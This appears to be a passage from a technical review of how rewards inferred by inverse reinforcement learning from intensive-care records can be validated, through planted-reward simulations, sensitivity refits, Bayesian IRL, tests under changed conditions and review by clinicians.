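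The first advantage a simulation can give a method is a planted reward of the same form the method assumes. Bica and colleagues planted a weighted sum and inferred a weighted sum, which also removes much of the ambiguity that theory predicts. Chang and colleagues did better by testing linear methods on a nonlinear reward, and the methods' failure was informative. But none of their planted rewards penalized treatment itself, as a reward for vasopressor dosing should. A harder test could include a penalty for each dose, a penalty for each change of dose (because changes take a nurse's time), or priorities that shift during the stay.

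The simulated clinicians also plan unrealistically well. Those in the sepsis simulation were optimal, and had computed the effect of every treatment in advance. Medkit can make clinicians less ideal by hiding some measurements from them, varying how consistent their choices are, or mixing several clinicians with different policies. When Chan and colleagues varied consistency, the ranking of imitation methods changed. Behavioural cloning was slightly behind the other methods when choices were most consistent, but ahead on average when they varied most. The method that performs best with perfectly consistent clinicians may therefore be the wrong choice for a real unit.

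Inconsistent choices can also help in inferring the reward when they reflect how strong the clinicians' preferences are, but they are misleading when they come from habit or workload, as the theory section explained. A fair simulation should include both kinds of variation and report them separately.

In these two studies, the records included every variable that affected the simulated decisions, but hospital records do not. Medkit separates variables that nobody sees, variables that only the simulated clinicians see, and variables that the researcher sees as well. A researcher can therefore have the simulated clinicians act on a full set of measurements, then delete a few before running IRL. Deleting measurements that appear in the planted reward is the most informative.

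Chang and colleagues also gave their methods the simulator's true transition model, which they described as resembling a perfectly trained one. For the hospital data they had to estimate the model, and their policy then gave higher doses than the clinicians did. They suggested that the estimated model might predict a difference only at larger doses. Bica and colleagues tested their method more strictly by learning the patients' responses from the simulated records, although those patients had only two measurements. Any fair simulation should also learn the responses from the records, and the records should be of realistic size. The sepsis simulation provided up to 100,000 decisions for 1,440 states, whereas the hospital study described each patient with 73 features.

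Some methods also need numbers that no hospital could provide. Bica and colleagues assume that the discount factor is known, and Chang and colleagues set it to 1 for real patients. Hao and colleagues need the average reward that some reference policy earns in each state, because decisions alone leave one number per state undetermined. A researcher who planted the reward can calculate this average, but would have to assume it for real clinicians. The researcher should also choose the method's settings without looking at the planted reward, since hospital records don't include the true reward.

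*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* warns that better average performance can conceal worse results on rare, high-consequence cases. An inferred reward could likewise be accurate for stable patients and wrong for those on very high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's models made most of their serious errors. Distances and regret are therefore worth reporting separately for the sickest simulated patients.

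Two further tests would show how much of a result comes from the method itself. A researcher could plant the drug-liking, neutral and drug-averse rewards in turn. The simulated clinicians would behave identically each time, so the method would return the same reward apart from chance, and that reward would show the method's bias when the decisions don't determine the reward. The researcher could also simulate clinicians who have no reward, for example by having them repeat the last dose nine times out of ten and otherwise follow a flow chart. An IRL method will normally still return a reward, since some reward fits almost any policy. If that reward looks clinically sensible, then a sensible-looking reward from real records is only weak evidence that the method has recovered the clinicians' priorities.

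The simulation would match the hospital most closely if the planted reward were the one the method had inferred from the real records. The researcher would use the estimated patient model to generate as many patients as the hospital had, record only the measurements in the real data, and run the method again. If it returned a very different reward, there would be little reason to trust the original. If it returned the same one, the researcher would still need to plant a few alternatives, such as the linear and curved rewards that Chang and colleagues inferred from the same hypotension patients, and check that the method could tell them apart.

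## Tests under changed assumptions and changed conditions

Researchers can't set the reward that real clinicians follow, but they can check an inferred reward in two ways. The first is to keep the same records, change the modelling choices and see which conclusions stay the same. The second is to keep the reward and see whether it predicts what clinicians do after something about their work has changed. Researchers have done parts of the first test with clinical records, but the best-known example of the second comes from economics.

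### Refitting with different modelling choices

The hypotension studies by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, Benac and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues used different time steps, measurements and treatment categories. All these choices are reasonable, so a conclusion about what clinicians want shouldn't depend on which ones a researcher made. Researchers can check this with a sensitivity analysis, refitting the reward under several reasonable choices.

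Goodness of fit doesn't help much in picking the right choice, because an unrestricted reward can reproduce the same decisions under any discount factor or transition model. The formula for a soft-optimal decision-maker's reward shows where these choices matter. Take two treatments $a$ and $b$ for the same patient state, and subtract one reward from the other:

$$r(s,a) - r(s,b) = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} - \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]\Big)$$

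The first term comes directly from the records. The second is the discounted difference in how well off the patient is likely to be afterwards, and it depends on the discount factor, the transition model and the values $V$.

Suppose clinicians give fluids to 80% of certain patients and wait with the other 20%, and the next state is worth 2 more on average after fluids. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inferred reward for fluids is 0.4 lower than for waiting, so clinicians seem to dislike giving fluids and do it only because patients do better afterward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 0.4 higher, and they seem to like giving them. If they gave fluids to 99% of these patients, the reward for fluids would be higher at both values of $\gamma$, by 2.8 and 3.6 respectively. These figures hold the value function $V$ fixed, but refitting with a different $\gamma$ would also change $V$, so the shift could be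 larger or smaller. Conclusions are most likely to change with $\gamma$ for treatments that clinicians choose only somewhat more often than the alternative and that strongly affect what happens next, which probably describes many vasopressor decisions.

Researchers usually assume a discount factor, $\gamma$. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known because identifying it from choices takes extra assumptions or extra information. The discount factor also has to change with the time step. If a researcher switches from hourly to half-hour steps and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.99, the weight of a reward 24 hours away falls from 0.79 to 0.62, and with ten-minute steps it falls to 0.24. This makes the modelled clinicians more short-sighted, which alone may change the inferred reward. Half-hour steps need a $\gamma$ of about 0.995 to keep the same horizon.

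The form of the reward also affects what it suggests about clinicians. Chan and van der Schaar inferred two kinds of reward from the same intensive-care records. One depended on the patient's state and the treatment. For an otherwise average patient, its reward for ventilating rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average. The other was the weighted sum of measurements in which blood pressure had the largest weight, and it had no treatment term. The first suggests that clinicians respond to low oxygen, and the second that they care most about blood pressure.

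Both rewards could be right, because the first describes when a ventilator is worth using and the second describes which states are good to be in. Chan and van der Schaar explain that when the reward depends only on the state, the policy has to account for how treatments change the patient. When the reward also depends on the treatment, it includes some information about those effects. A high reward for ventilating a patient who is short of oxygen may then mean little more than that ventilation helps.

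Another test is to change which patients go into the fit. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, ran IRL on intensive-care records, removed the treatment histories that departed significantly from the consensus, and ran IRL again. The benefit varied by disease, and the effect differed between demographic groups. A reward that changes a lot after pruning depended heavily on the unusual cases. But an unusual treatment may have been right for an unusual patient, such as someone with chronic hypertension who needs a higher blood pressure. The remaining decisions are also closer to the consensus by construction, so a better fit after pruning is weak evidence for the second reward.

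Researchers comparing refits first have to ignore differences in scale and shaping. It's easier to write down the conclusions in words beforehand, for example "clinicians avoid high vasopressor doses even when pressure is low", and check each one in every refit. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez saw their results vary between runs, so repeating the fit with only the random seed changed gives a useful baseline. If changing the discount factor changes the reward no more than changing the seed does, the discount factor probably isn't the problem.

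Yu and colleagues' comparison with equal weights was in effect a sensitivity test, and their conclusion about doctors' priorities failed it.

A conclusion may survive every refit because all the refits shared an assumption. For example, if every version sets the reward for no treatment to zero, that assumption may be why they all imply that clinicians favor vasopressors. The choices most worth varying are therefore those that the decisions don't determine, such as the anchor (here, zero reward for no treatment) or the penalty that keeps rewards small. Equivalent rewards give the same difference in value between two policies, but van der Laan and colleagues warn that this generally fails under another discount factor.

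### Bayesian IRL and the spread over rewards

Bayesian IRL has a partial sensitivity analysis built in. It assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of returning only one:

$$p(r \mid \text{records}) \propto p(\text{records} \mid r)\; p(r)$$

The prior, $p(r)$, is how plausible each reward was before anyone looked at the records. The middle term is the probability that clinicians pursuing $r$ would have made the recorded decisions. If the result, called the posterior, is tightly concentrated for some kind of patient, the model and the records together make other rewards unlikely for those patients.

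Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their version samples possible rewards with a random walk and solves a reinforcement learning problem for each one. With neural networks, each solution can take hours, and the method needs thousands. Chan and van der Schaar replaced the random walk with an approximation that trains the reward and the policy together. Their reward network outputs a mean and a variance, and training penalises rewards that differ from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

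One test used a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between squares, with a known true reward. Expert behaviour was computed with value iteration, and the reward was then inferred from that behaviour. Uncertainty, measured by the posterior standard deviation, was lowest on the squares the expert visited often and highest on those no demonstration reached.

In a hospital, the same map would mark the patient states that clinicians rarely saw and the doses they rarely gave. An inferred reward is least trustworthy there, as with the Mirage reward in the section on simulated patients. Chan and van der Schaar suggest using the uncertainty to decide where to collect more data and to make software more cautious about treatments whose rewards are poorly known.

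Low uncertainty on well-visited squares is harder to interpret. Equivalent rewards give the recorded decisions the same probability, so when a researcher compares two of them, the middle term cancels:

$$\frac{p(r_1 \mid \text{records})}{p(r_2 \mid \text{records})} = \frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}$$

When two rewards predict the same decisions, the odds between them stay the same as in the prior, however many patients the hospital adds. For example, a standard normal prior on each reward value would give the drug-liking vasopressor reward from the theory section odds of more than a million to one over the neutral one, just because its values are closer to zero. So the posterior can be narrow because the prior was narrow.

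The approximation may also hide some uncertainty. Shaping can make the rewards for several states wrong together, and a separate mean and variance for each state can't represent such joint errors. The discount factor also stays fixed, as does the parameter for how consistently clinicians choose better actions. Bayesian IRL therefore still needs a sensitivity analysis, especially of its prior. Where the posterior moves with the prior, the records contain little information about the reward.

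### How much missing information would make clinicians look optimal?

The pruning study treated decisions that departed from the consensus as probably suboptimal. In later work with Hüyük and Sharma, two of its researchers, Benac and Doshi-Velez, assume instead that clinicians acted near-optimally on everything they knew, and that the records leave some of it out. They then ask how little unrecorded information would be needed to make the clinicians' decisions look optimal.

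Each patient's stay $n$ gets its own set of numbers, $z_n$, which stands for whatever the clinicians knew about that patient and the database lacks. The method looks for the smallest additions that bring the mismatch between the clinicians' decisions and the model's policy below a chosen limit, $\zeta$:

$$\min_{z,\,r}\ \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} \big\lVert a_{nt} - \pi_r(z_n, x_{nt}) \big\rVert \le \zeta$$

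Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded part of the patient's state and $a_{nt}$ is what the clinicians did. If the limit is loose, every $z_n$ can be zero, which gives ordinary IRL. A tighter limit forces some of them to be nonzero.

The smallest additions can be identified only if their units are fixed. Otherwise the model could divide every $z_n$ by 100 and multiply its effect on the reward by 100, which would make the missing information look almost negligible. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how $z_n$ enters the reward. They place reference points among the recorded patient states, and $z_n$ gives each stay one bonus or penalty per treatment at each point. When the patient's state is near a reference point, the model adds the stay's bonuses and penalties at that point to the shared reward, and the effect fades with distance. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the absolute values of its bonuses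 and penalties.

For example, most patients with a pressure near 60 might get fluids, while one patient's doctors always choose a vasopressor. A single bonus for vasopressors at the nearest reference point could explain all those decisions. The bonus counts once for the whole stay, however many hours it affects.

The first phase of fitting is ordinary IRL with every $z_n$ at zero, which produces the shared reward. The second phase freezes that reward and fits the additions, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty discourages improvements in fit by any other means, so the additions should explain only what the shared reward could not.

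Benac and colleagues first checked whether the size of the additions tracks the amount of hidden information. In a simple navigation task, the expert knew whether to turn left or right at the centre, but the recorded position didn't show which. Ordinary IRL matched 67.9% of the moves at the centre, and the additions raised this to 99.6% with an average size of 1.2. A second task had two turning points. The size was 1.1 when the same hidden fact governed both turns and 2.7 when a separate one governed each, so it grew with the number of hidden facts and not with the number of places where they mattered.

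They then used a simulator of low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Each month, for up to 30 months, simulated experts saw the drug concentration, the diameters of three kinds of tumour tissue and the month, and decided whether to give chemotherapy. The researchers generated 500 treatment histories and hid different features from the IRL method. Finally, they applied the method to 1,684 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-IV. The patients were aged 18 to 80, had a blood pressure of 65 mmHg or below and stayed for at least 24 hours.

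| Records | What the method could use | Matched by ordinary IRL | Matched with additions | Average size of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tumours | Everything except dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated tumours | Dormant tissue, damaged dormant tissue and month | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulated tumours | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| MIMIC-IV | All 14 clinical measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
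| MIMIC-IV | Weakly predictive measurements and time | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| MIMIC-IV | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the simulator, the additions grew as the researchers hid more features, and they were largest in the months where ordinary IRL predicted worst. This is good evidence that their size measures missing information when the experts are near-optimal. The simulator also had a planted reward, which favoured tumour shrinkage and penalised drug exposure, but Benac and colleagues did not report how close the shared reward came to it as they hid more features. That comparison would have shown how much missing information distorts the inferred reward, which matters more here than how much information is missing.

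The hospital results have the same pattern. With all 14 measurements, the additions needed were about 59% smaller than with time alone. Weakly predictive measurements made almost no difference, so the size seems to depend on whether the recorded data are relevant to the decisions, not on how many measurements there are. The figure of 5.63 can't be interpreted on its own because it is in units of the reward and depends on the temperature, which Benac and colleagues held at 0.3 so that they could compare sizes.

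The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is not evidence that the inferred reward is right, because it comes from per-stay additions fitted to the same decisions they then explain. The shared reward was frozen before the second phase and still matches only 63.2% of decisions by itself. With 30 reference points and four treatments, each stay gets 120 adjustable numbers, while the average stay has only about 59 hourly decisions. The size penalty keeps most of those numbers small but still leaves plenty of room to fit one patient's history. Benac and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, $z_n$ could encode the whole sequence of treatments and match every decision, whatever the shared reward was.

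The model given only the time matched 90.2% of decisions, slightly more than the model with all the measurements, even though its shared reward contained nothing about the patient's blood pressure or lactate. A new patient would have no fitted $z_n$ until clinicians had made some decisions, so these percentages aren't comparable with action matching on held-out patients.

The additions may also reflect preferences or working conditions rather than missing information. One doctor may prefer fluids, or staff on a busy night may leave infusions alone. Because $z_n$ changes the reward for one stay, a doctor with different aims looks the same in this model as a doctor who knew something the database left out. Benac and colleagues choose to keep a single shared reward, and they acknowledge that other methods explain the same variation with several decision-makers or several rewards.

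Their method is still useful for judging a dataset, since small additions would support more confidence in later analyses and large ones would call for caution or better records. A closely related approach from statistics could help validate a reward. Statisticians estimate how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to overturn a particular result. Here, they would look for the smallest addition that could reverse a stated conclusion, such as that clinicians dislike high doses. If a tiny addition could reverse it, that conclusion is unreliable.

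### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

A sensitivity analysis can at most show how many rewards fit the old decisions. Those rewards may disagree once treatments work differently, as the three vasopressor rewards did. If researchers infer a reward before conditions change, they can compare its predictions with what clinicians do afterward and catch errors that testing on held-out patients would miss.

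Economists have run this kind of test on a model of family decisions. PROGRESA, a Mexican programme, paid families a subsidy if their children attended school, and a randomised experiment measured its effect. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, modelled how parents decide about schooling and having children, and estimated the model without any data from after the programme began. The working-paper version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, specifies that the data came from control families and from treatment families before the experiment, so none of them had received the subsidy. The model's predictions of how subsidised families would respond tracked the experimental results.

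The model could predict the effect of a school subsidy that nobody in the data had received because children who attend school give up a wage, and that wage differed between communities. If a higher wage keeps some children out of school, a subsidy should bring some back, as a lower wage would. This prediction assumes that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, which may not be quite true.

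This was a demanding test of whether parents plan ahead as the model assumes and whether the model had the right exchange rate between money and schooling. It couldn't have distinguished between rewards that were equivalent in the original data, because such rewards predict the same behavior under a subsidy of known size, just as they did under the known penalty on vasopressor doses in the theory section.

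Rawat and Rust cite other successes. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used data from a control group to estimate a model of how people read serialised fiction, and the model accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that rewards inferred from human drivers could guide an automated vehicle in situations not covered in its training. Rawat and Rust conclude that such predictions can be accurate when the identifying assumptions are at least approximately right, but that these assumptions are hard to verify.

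### What could serve as a test in medicine

The most obvious way to test a reward is to apply it at another hospital. The researcher would infer the reward from the first hospital's records, estimate a new transition model at the second, and compute the policy that the reward implies there. They would then compare this policy with what the second hospital's clinicians did. The comparison needs two baselines: a policy cloned from the first hospital, which shows how well copying old habits would do, and one cloned from the second, which gives a rough upper limit. If the first clone does as well as the reward's policy, the two hospitals may be too similar for the test to distinguish the reward from copied habits.

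Policies can fail to transfer. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) gives the example of a hospital where patients with an otherwise irrelevant illness happen to receive a treatment more often. A policy that learns to look for that illness will withhold the treatment elsewhere from patients who need it. To test a remedy, the researchers divided MIMIC-III patients into three groups of 2,000 and added noise variables that agreed with the clinicians' ventilation decisions 10% and 20% of the time in the two training groups, and 80% of the time in the test group. This controlled test shows whether a policy relies on spurious clues. But the shift is artificial, patients respond to treatment the same way in all three groups, and the test evaluates the policy, not a reward.

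A drug shortage makes a good test because it has a clear date and usually has nothing to do with what doctors want. Suppose clinicians treat one type of hypotensive patient with a vasopressor 60% of the time, fluids 30% and waiting 10%, and then the vasopressor runs out. A cloned policy with that option deleted would scale up the others to 75% fluids and 25% waiting. A model with a reward also accounts for the vasopressor still being unavailable at the next step if the patient stays hypotensive. If that happens with probability 0.5 after fluids and 0.8 after waiting, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the model predicts fluids 83% of the time.

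A drug shortage could show whether clinicians look ahead as the model assumes. It can't single out their reward, because van der Laan and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards predict the same choices under any restriction of the available treatments. To separate equivalent rewards, the shortage would have to change how patients respond, for instance by forcing doctors to use a weaker substitute. Even then, a reward that scores treatments by name has no score for a drug that clinicians weren't using before. A reward that scores the patient's next state, like the one Chang and colleagues inferred, could still be used to make a prediction.

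If a new protocol lowers a hospital's blood-pressure target for older patients, a reward accurately inferred from the old records should predict later treatment badly, because the aim has changed. A protocol that changes only how staff carry out treatment could be more informative, and could help to explain the average pressure of 75 mmHg in the Canadian vasopressor study. If a unit let nurses lower the dose without a new order and pressures fell towards 65, delay in turning infusions down would be the better explanation. If pressures stayed at 75, a preference for higher pressure would look more likely.

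No clinical study appears to have tested whether a reward inferred at one hospital predicts decisions at another. There is also no obvious example involving a drug shortage or a new protocol, although one may exist. The closest attempt is *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), which proposed to learn a policy from sepsis patients treated under one national guideline and apply it to patients treated under another. Its data cover 9,306 sepsis cases from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 from the 12 hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, with records from 2015 onwards.

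The paper reports how well behavioural cloning predicts treatment (an AUC of 0.83 for 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose). It leaves the comparison between groups and the IRL results to future work. Even when finished, that comparison would mainly show that treatment had changed. To learn whether the aims had changed, the researchers would also need to check whether one reward could explain the decisions under both guidelines.

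### When aims and patients change too

A prediction may fail even if the reward was right. The second hospital may have different aims, or its patients may differ in ways the records don't capture. During a shortage, doctors may save the remaining drug for the sickest patients, an aim the old reward doesn't include. Referrals may also change, so patients who arrive during the shortage aren't comparable with earlier ones.

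Clinicians' beliefs are a further complication. Rawat and Rust explain that these models usually assume people's expectations match the true probabilities, which may not be the case for a while after a change. Doctors who have just switched to an unfamiliar drug may use it cautiously for months because they don't yet know how well it works, and an IRL method could mistake this caution for a dislike of the drug. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers could infer servers' beliefs about their chances because they could reasonably assume that servers wanted to win the game. In a hospital, doctors' beliefs and aims are both uncertain.

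A correct prediction can also mislead. Staff may keep their old practices out of habit, and any reward that predicts little change will then look good. The cloned policy from before the change is therefore an important baseline.

Cao and colleagues' method of equating the reward in two environments assumes that the reward is the same in both, but it can also test that assumption. With $n$ states and $k$ treatments, there are $nk$ equations and $2n$ unknown values, one per state in each environment. With two treatments there are as many equations as unknowns, so a shared reward can usually be made to fit. With 25 treatments there are 25 equations for every two unknowns, so the researcher could find that no single reward explains both environments. That could mean that clinicians' aims changed, or that the discount factor, a transition model or the soft-optimal assumption is wrong. Real estimates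 are noisy and the equations will never hold exactly, so the researcher would also have to work out how large a discrepancy chance could produce.

Comparison units help more. PROGRESA was a randomised experiment, so subsidised and unsubsidised families should have had the same preferences on average. Wolpin and Todd could therefore attribute any difference in behaviour to the subsidy. A hospital system introducing new infusion pumps or faster laboratory tests could similarly choose at random which units get them first. Researchers would infer the reward from the units still waiting and use it to predict decisions in the units that went first. A trial that assigns blood-pressure targets, like OPTPRESS, wouldn't work here because it changes what the doctors are aiming for.

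## Review by clinicians

Some rewards fit the records but can be ruled out only with knowledge from outside them. One example is the reward in the theory section under which doctors dislike each vasopressor dose by 43 units. Clinicians have this kind of knowledge, so researchers ask them whether an inferred reward looks right. The strength of their approval as evidence depends mainly on whether they would also have approved a wrong reward.

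### What reviewers can look at

When an inferred reward is a neural network that nobody can read directly, reviewers see something derived from it instead. The errors they can find depend on what they are shown.

| What reviewers see | An error they could catch | An error they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per measurement | Lower systolic pressure counts as better, as in Chang and colleagues' linear reward | Credit given to the wrong one of two measurements that move together |
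| One curve per measurement | A heart rate of 20 scores well, as in Chang and colleagues' curved reward | A wrong score for a combination of values |
| Ranges, with a score for each combination | A cut-off or an ordering that makes no clinical sense | Anything about a measurement or treatment that the ranges leave out |
| Pairs of patient courses to rank | The reward favours heavy vasopressor use where reviewers don't | Errors that none of the chosen pairs involves |
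| The policy the reward implies | The policy never gives a vasopressor | Any difference between equivalent rewards |

A correct reward can also look wrong because of how it is written. Reward shaping can turn the aim of normal blood pressure into a reward that subtracts a point for every step the pressure stays normal, and a reviewer might well object to that. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search through the shaped versions of a reward for one that is easy to read, such as the one with the most scores near zero. In a test where an agent earned a point for reaching a goal square on a grid, shaping had scattered rewards across the other squares, and the search recovered something close to the original. It helped much less with rewards learned by adversarial IRL, which suggests that those contained real errors as well as harmless shaping.

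They also propose letting users choose from several simple versions. That makes sense for someone trying to understand a reward, but it's risky in a validation because reviewers could pick the version that best fits what they already believe about themselves.

Reviewers may also learn more from invented cases than from typical ones. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward on a similar grid, where the true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward closely matched the true one on ordinary moves. They then tested it in situations that never occurred in training. With the goal removed, it was still close to 1, and with two goals, it was close to 0 even when the agent reached one. The network had apparently learned to give a high reward when no goal was visible, which is correct as long as there is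 exactly one goal and the agent hides it by standing on it.

A clinician could score an invented patient whose measurements don't follow their usual relationship, such as one with a high systolic but ordinary mean blood pressure. Comparing that score with the inferred reward's would expose the wrong sign in Chang and colleagues' linear reward, even if nobody had inspected its weights.

### One intensivist's verdict

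Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had a practising intensivist review the reward they inferred in their 2020 study of hypotension. They had designed the reward to be readable. The intensivists they interviewed tended to think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, so the reward uses low, medium and high ranges for mean arterial pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing). The program learned the cut-offs between ranges from the data. A penalty in training pushed weak scores towards zero, which left only about 73 of the 243 combinations of ranges with a score worth interpreting.

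The reviewer agreed with the best and worst scores. The worst went to combinations such as low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate, and the best to stable or high blood pressure with good urine output. He confirmed that vasopressors and fluids are meant to raise blood pressure and urine output. The trends for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also matched his view of better health.

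His view of the cut-offs was more mixed. The upper one for blood pressure made sense to him, and the lower one for urine output matched the level at which he would act. The lower cut-off for blood pressure, about 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but he suggested that a doctor might treat a pressure of 55 to avoid one of 47. The ranges for the other three measurements differed from his own. He thought this might be because blood pressure and urine output are the main targets of treatment, so the signals for the rest would be weaker.

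The explanation for 47 is reasonable, because a reward scores how bad a state is and the policy determines when to act. But the same explanation could be given for almost any low cut-off. The researchers could have tested it by checking whether the policy computed from this reward steps up treatment at around 55, as it should if doctors treat at 55 to stay away from 47.

The reviewer objected to some of the intermediate scores because in places the reward penalised creatinine levels more than blood pressure levels. He pointed out that vasopressors and fluids affect creatinine much less than blood pressure. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggested that the inconsistency might arise because the reward matched only 64% of clinicians' decisions.

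They had also noticed that the order of the intermediate combinations changed each time they ran the method, while the extreme ones stayed much the same. The scores the expert rejected were therefore in the part of the scale where the order was unstable. That makes his objection more credible, but rerunning the program would have raised the same doubt. Rerunning can't show that the stable part is right, since every run uses the same five measurements and the same form of reward.

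Extreme values are an easy test for an inferred reward. Anyone with medical training would expect low blood pressure and low urine output to score badly, and a reward that only ranked patients by how sick they are would pass the same inspection. The researchers found it interesting that clinicians might implicitly be protecting heart rate and lactate, which the treatments don't directly target. They may be, but lactate tends to be high in patients with low blood pressure, and the method could have picked up the trend from that alone.

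The reward the reviewer saw scored only the patient's state, so it couldn't include the goal of keeping vasopressor doses low, the researchers' own example of an aim that doctors forget to mention. He didn't see the unconstrained neural-network reward, which had predicted decisions better, because the researchers had no clear way to summarise it. They tried to approximate it with a decision tree of 243 leaves, but the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, where guessing 0 every time would give a typical error of at most 1.

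### Larger panels

In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. The researchers' method models doctors' decisions about whether to order an MRI brain scan at each six-monthly visit of people in an Alzheimer's disease database. It draws a doctor's policy as a triangle whose corners stand for normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. A point in the triangle represents the doctor's current belief about the patient, and a line separates the beliefs that tend to lead to a scan from those that don't.

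Nine clinicians took the survey without knowing about the paper or which method the researchers were proposing. After a short introduction to rewards and belief triangles, they read a hypothesis about the decisions and chose the display that expressed it most easily. All nine preferred the triangle to a record of tests and results for showing one patient's history. Seven preferred the line in the triangle to a reward function for showing the policy. That is a modest majority, since nine people choosing at random would give the triangle seven or more votes about 9% of the time. One of the seven also thought doctors would find the reward display more familiar.

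A clear display can illustrate a false claim. One clinician said the triangle best described the researchers' "(false) hypothesis" that the scan had made a diagnosis of mild impairment more likely, and added, "I really like the triangles." This clinician thought that doctors order the scan to exclude other causes of the symptoms, and had probably done so here because the patient's test scores were getting slightly worse.

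*POETREE* (2022) repeated the procedure with five practising physicians, who also didn't know which method the researchers had developed. All five gave the same ranking, with a decision tree first. They said its flow chart was the display most like their own approach to care, and that reward functions represent medical thinking less faithfully. The researchers said that more participants would make the result more reliable.

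None of these 14 clinicians had to judge whether an inferred reward was true, but their answers suggest that clinicians find a policy easier to judge than a reward. Because different rewards can imply the same policy, a panel's approval of the policy doesn't show that the inferred reward is the true one. It mostly confirms that the reward reproduces decisions, which researchers can test more easily on held-out records.

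### Why a wrong reward might win approval

Suppose a reviewer approves a correct reward 90% of the time and a wrong but plausible one 70% of the time. If the researchers thought their reward had an even chance of being right, the reviewer's approval should raise that chance only to 56%. If the reviewer approved 20% of wrong rewards instead, approval should raise it to 82%. Nobody knows these rates for the 2020 review, because the intensivist saw only one reward.

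Clinicians could easily approve many wrong rewards, since they are good at finding reasons for what other clinicians do. A simulation by Hüyük and colleagues produced a wrong account that sounds reasonable. Their simulated doctors started out unsure whether a patient was ill, and tended to declare the patient healthy after two negative tests. The test missed 40% of illnesses, but the doctors believed it missed only 20%, so they were 90% sure when they stopped testing. A method that assumed they knew the true error rate inferred that they were willing to stop when only about 70% sure.

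A reviewer who saw either figure could probably defend it, because at 70% the doctors seem to be avoiding unnecessary tests and at 90% they seem careful. Only the 90% figure is right. The 70% figure makes the doctors look careless when they were misinformed.

Reviewers also describe their own motives imperfectly. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England, to rate how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. The researchers fitted a regression for each doctor to see which facts had influenced the ratings, then asked the doctors how much weight they had given each fact. They obtained usable ratings from 33 doctors and interviewed 34.

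| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Hypertension | 27 | 7 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 |

Doctors who said they ignored a fact usually had ignored it, but those who said they used one may or may not have done so. If reviewers of an inferred reward behave the same way, their claims to ignore a fact deserve more trust than their claims to use one.

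Part of the gap may be statistical, since with 130 cases a doctor's small but real use of family history could fail to reach significance. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) argues that such studies compare two attempts to recover a policy, one from the person's decisions and one from their own description. Either attempt can be wrong, so a mismatch needn't mean that the person lacks insight. Likewise, when a clinician rejects an inferred reward, the error may be in the inferred reward or in the clinician's account of their own decisions.

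Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, rejected two explanations for the mismatch between doctors' stated policies and the information they used: that it was an artefact of fitting linear models, and that doctors had insight they couldn't put into words. Stated policies resembled the information doctors chose to look at more than the information they used. Harries also found support for the idea that stated policies reflect an ideal of how to decide. A reviewer who says that lactate matters may therefore be reporting that doctors check lactate, or that they ought to.

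Doctors may also disagree with each other. In the Plymouth study, the agreement statistic across all the ratings was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.23 between pairs of doctors. They disagreed most clearly about smoking. It raises the risk of heart disease, yet 11 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, and 3 were more likely. Some who were reluctant to prescribe said the drug would be wasted while the patient smoked, and some said they saw no reason to help people who wouldn't help themselves. An inferred reward that gave less credit for treating smokers would describe those doctors correctly, but a reviewer who favored treating smokers would probably call it a mistake.

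The reviewers are often not the people who made the decisions. The records used in the 2020 review ended in 2012, and the nurses and doctors who adjusted the doses did not contribute to the review. A reviewer from elsewhere can tell researchers whether a goal is medically sensible, but knows less about whether the unit that produced the records pursued it.

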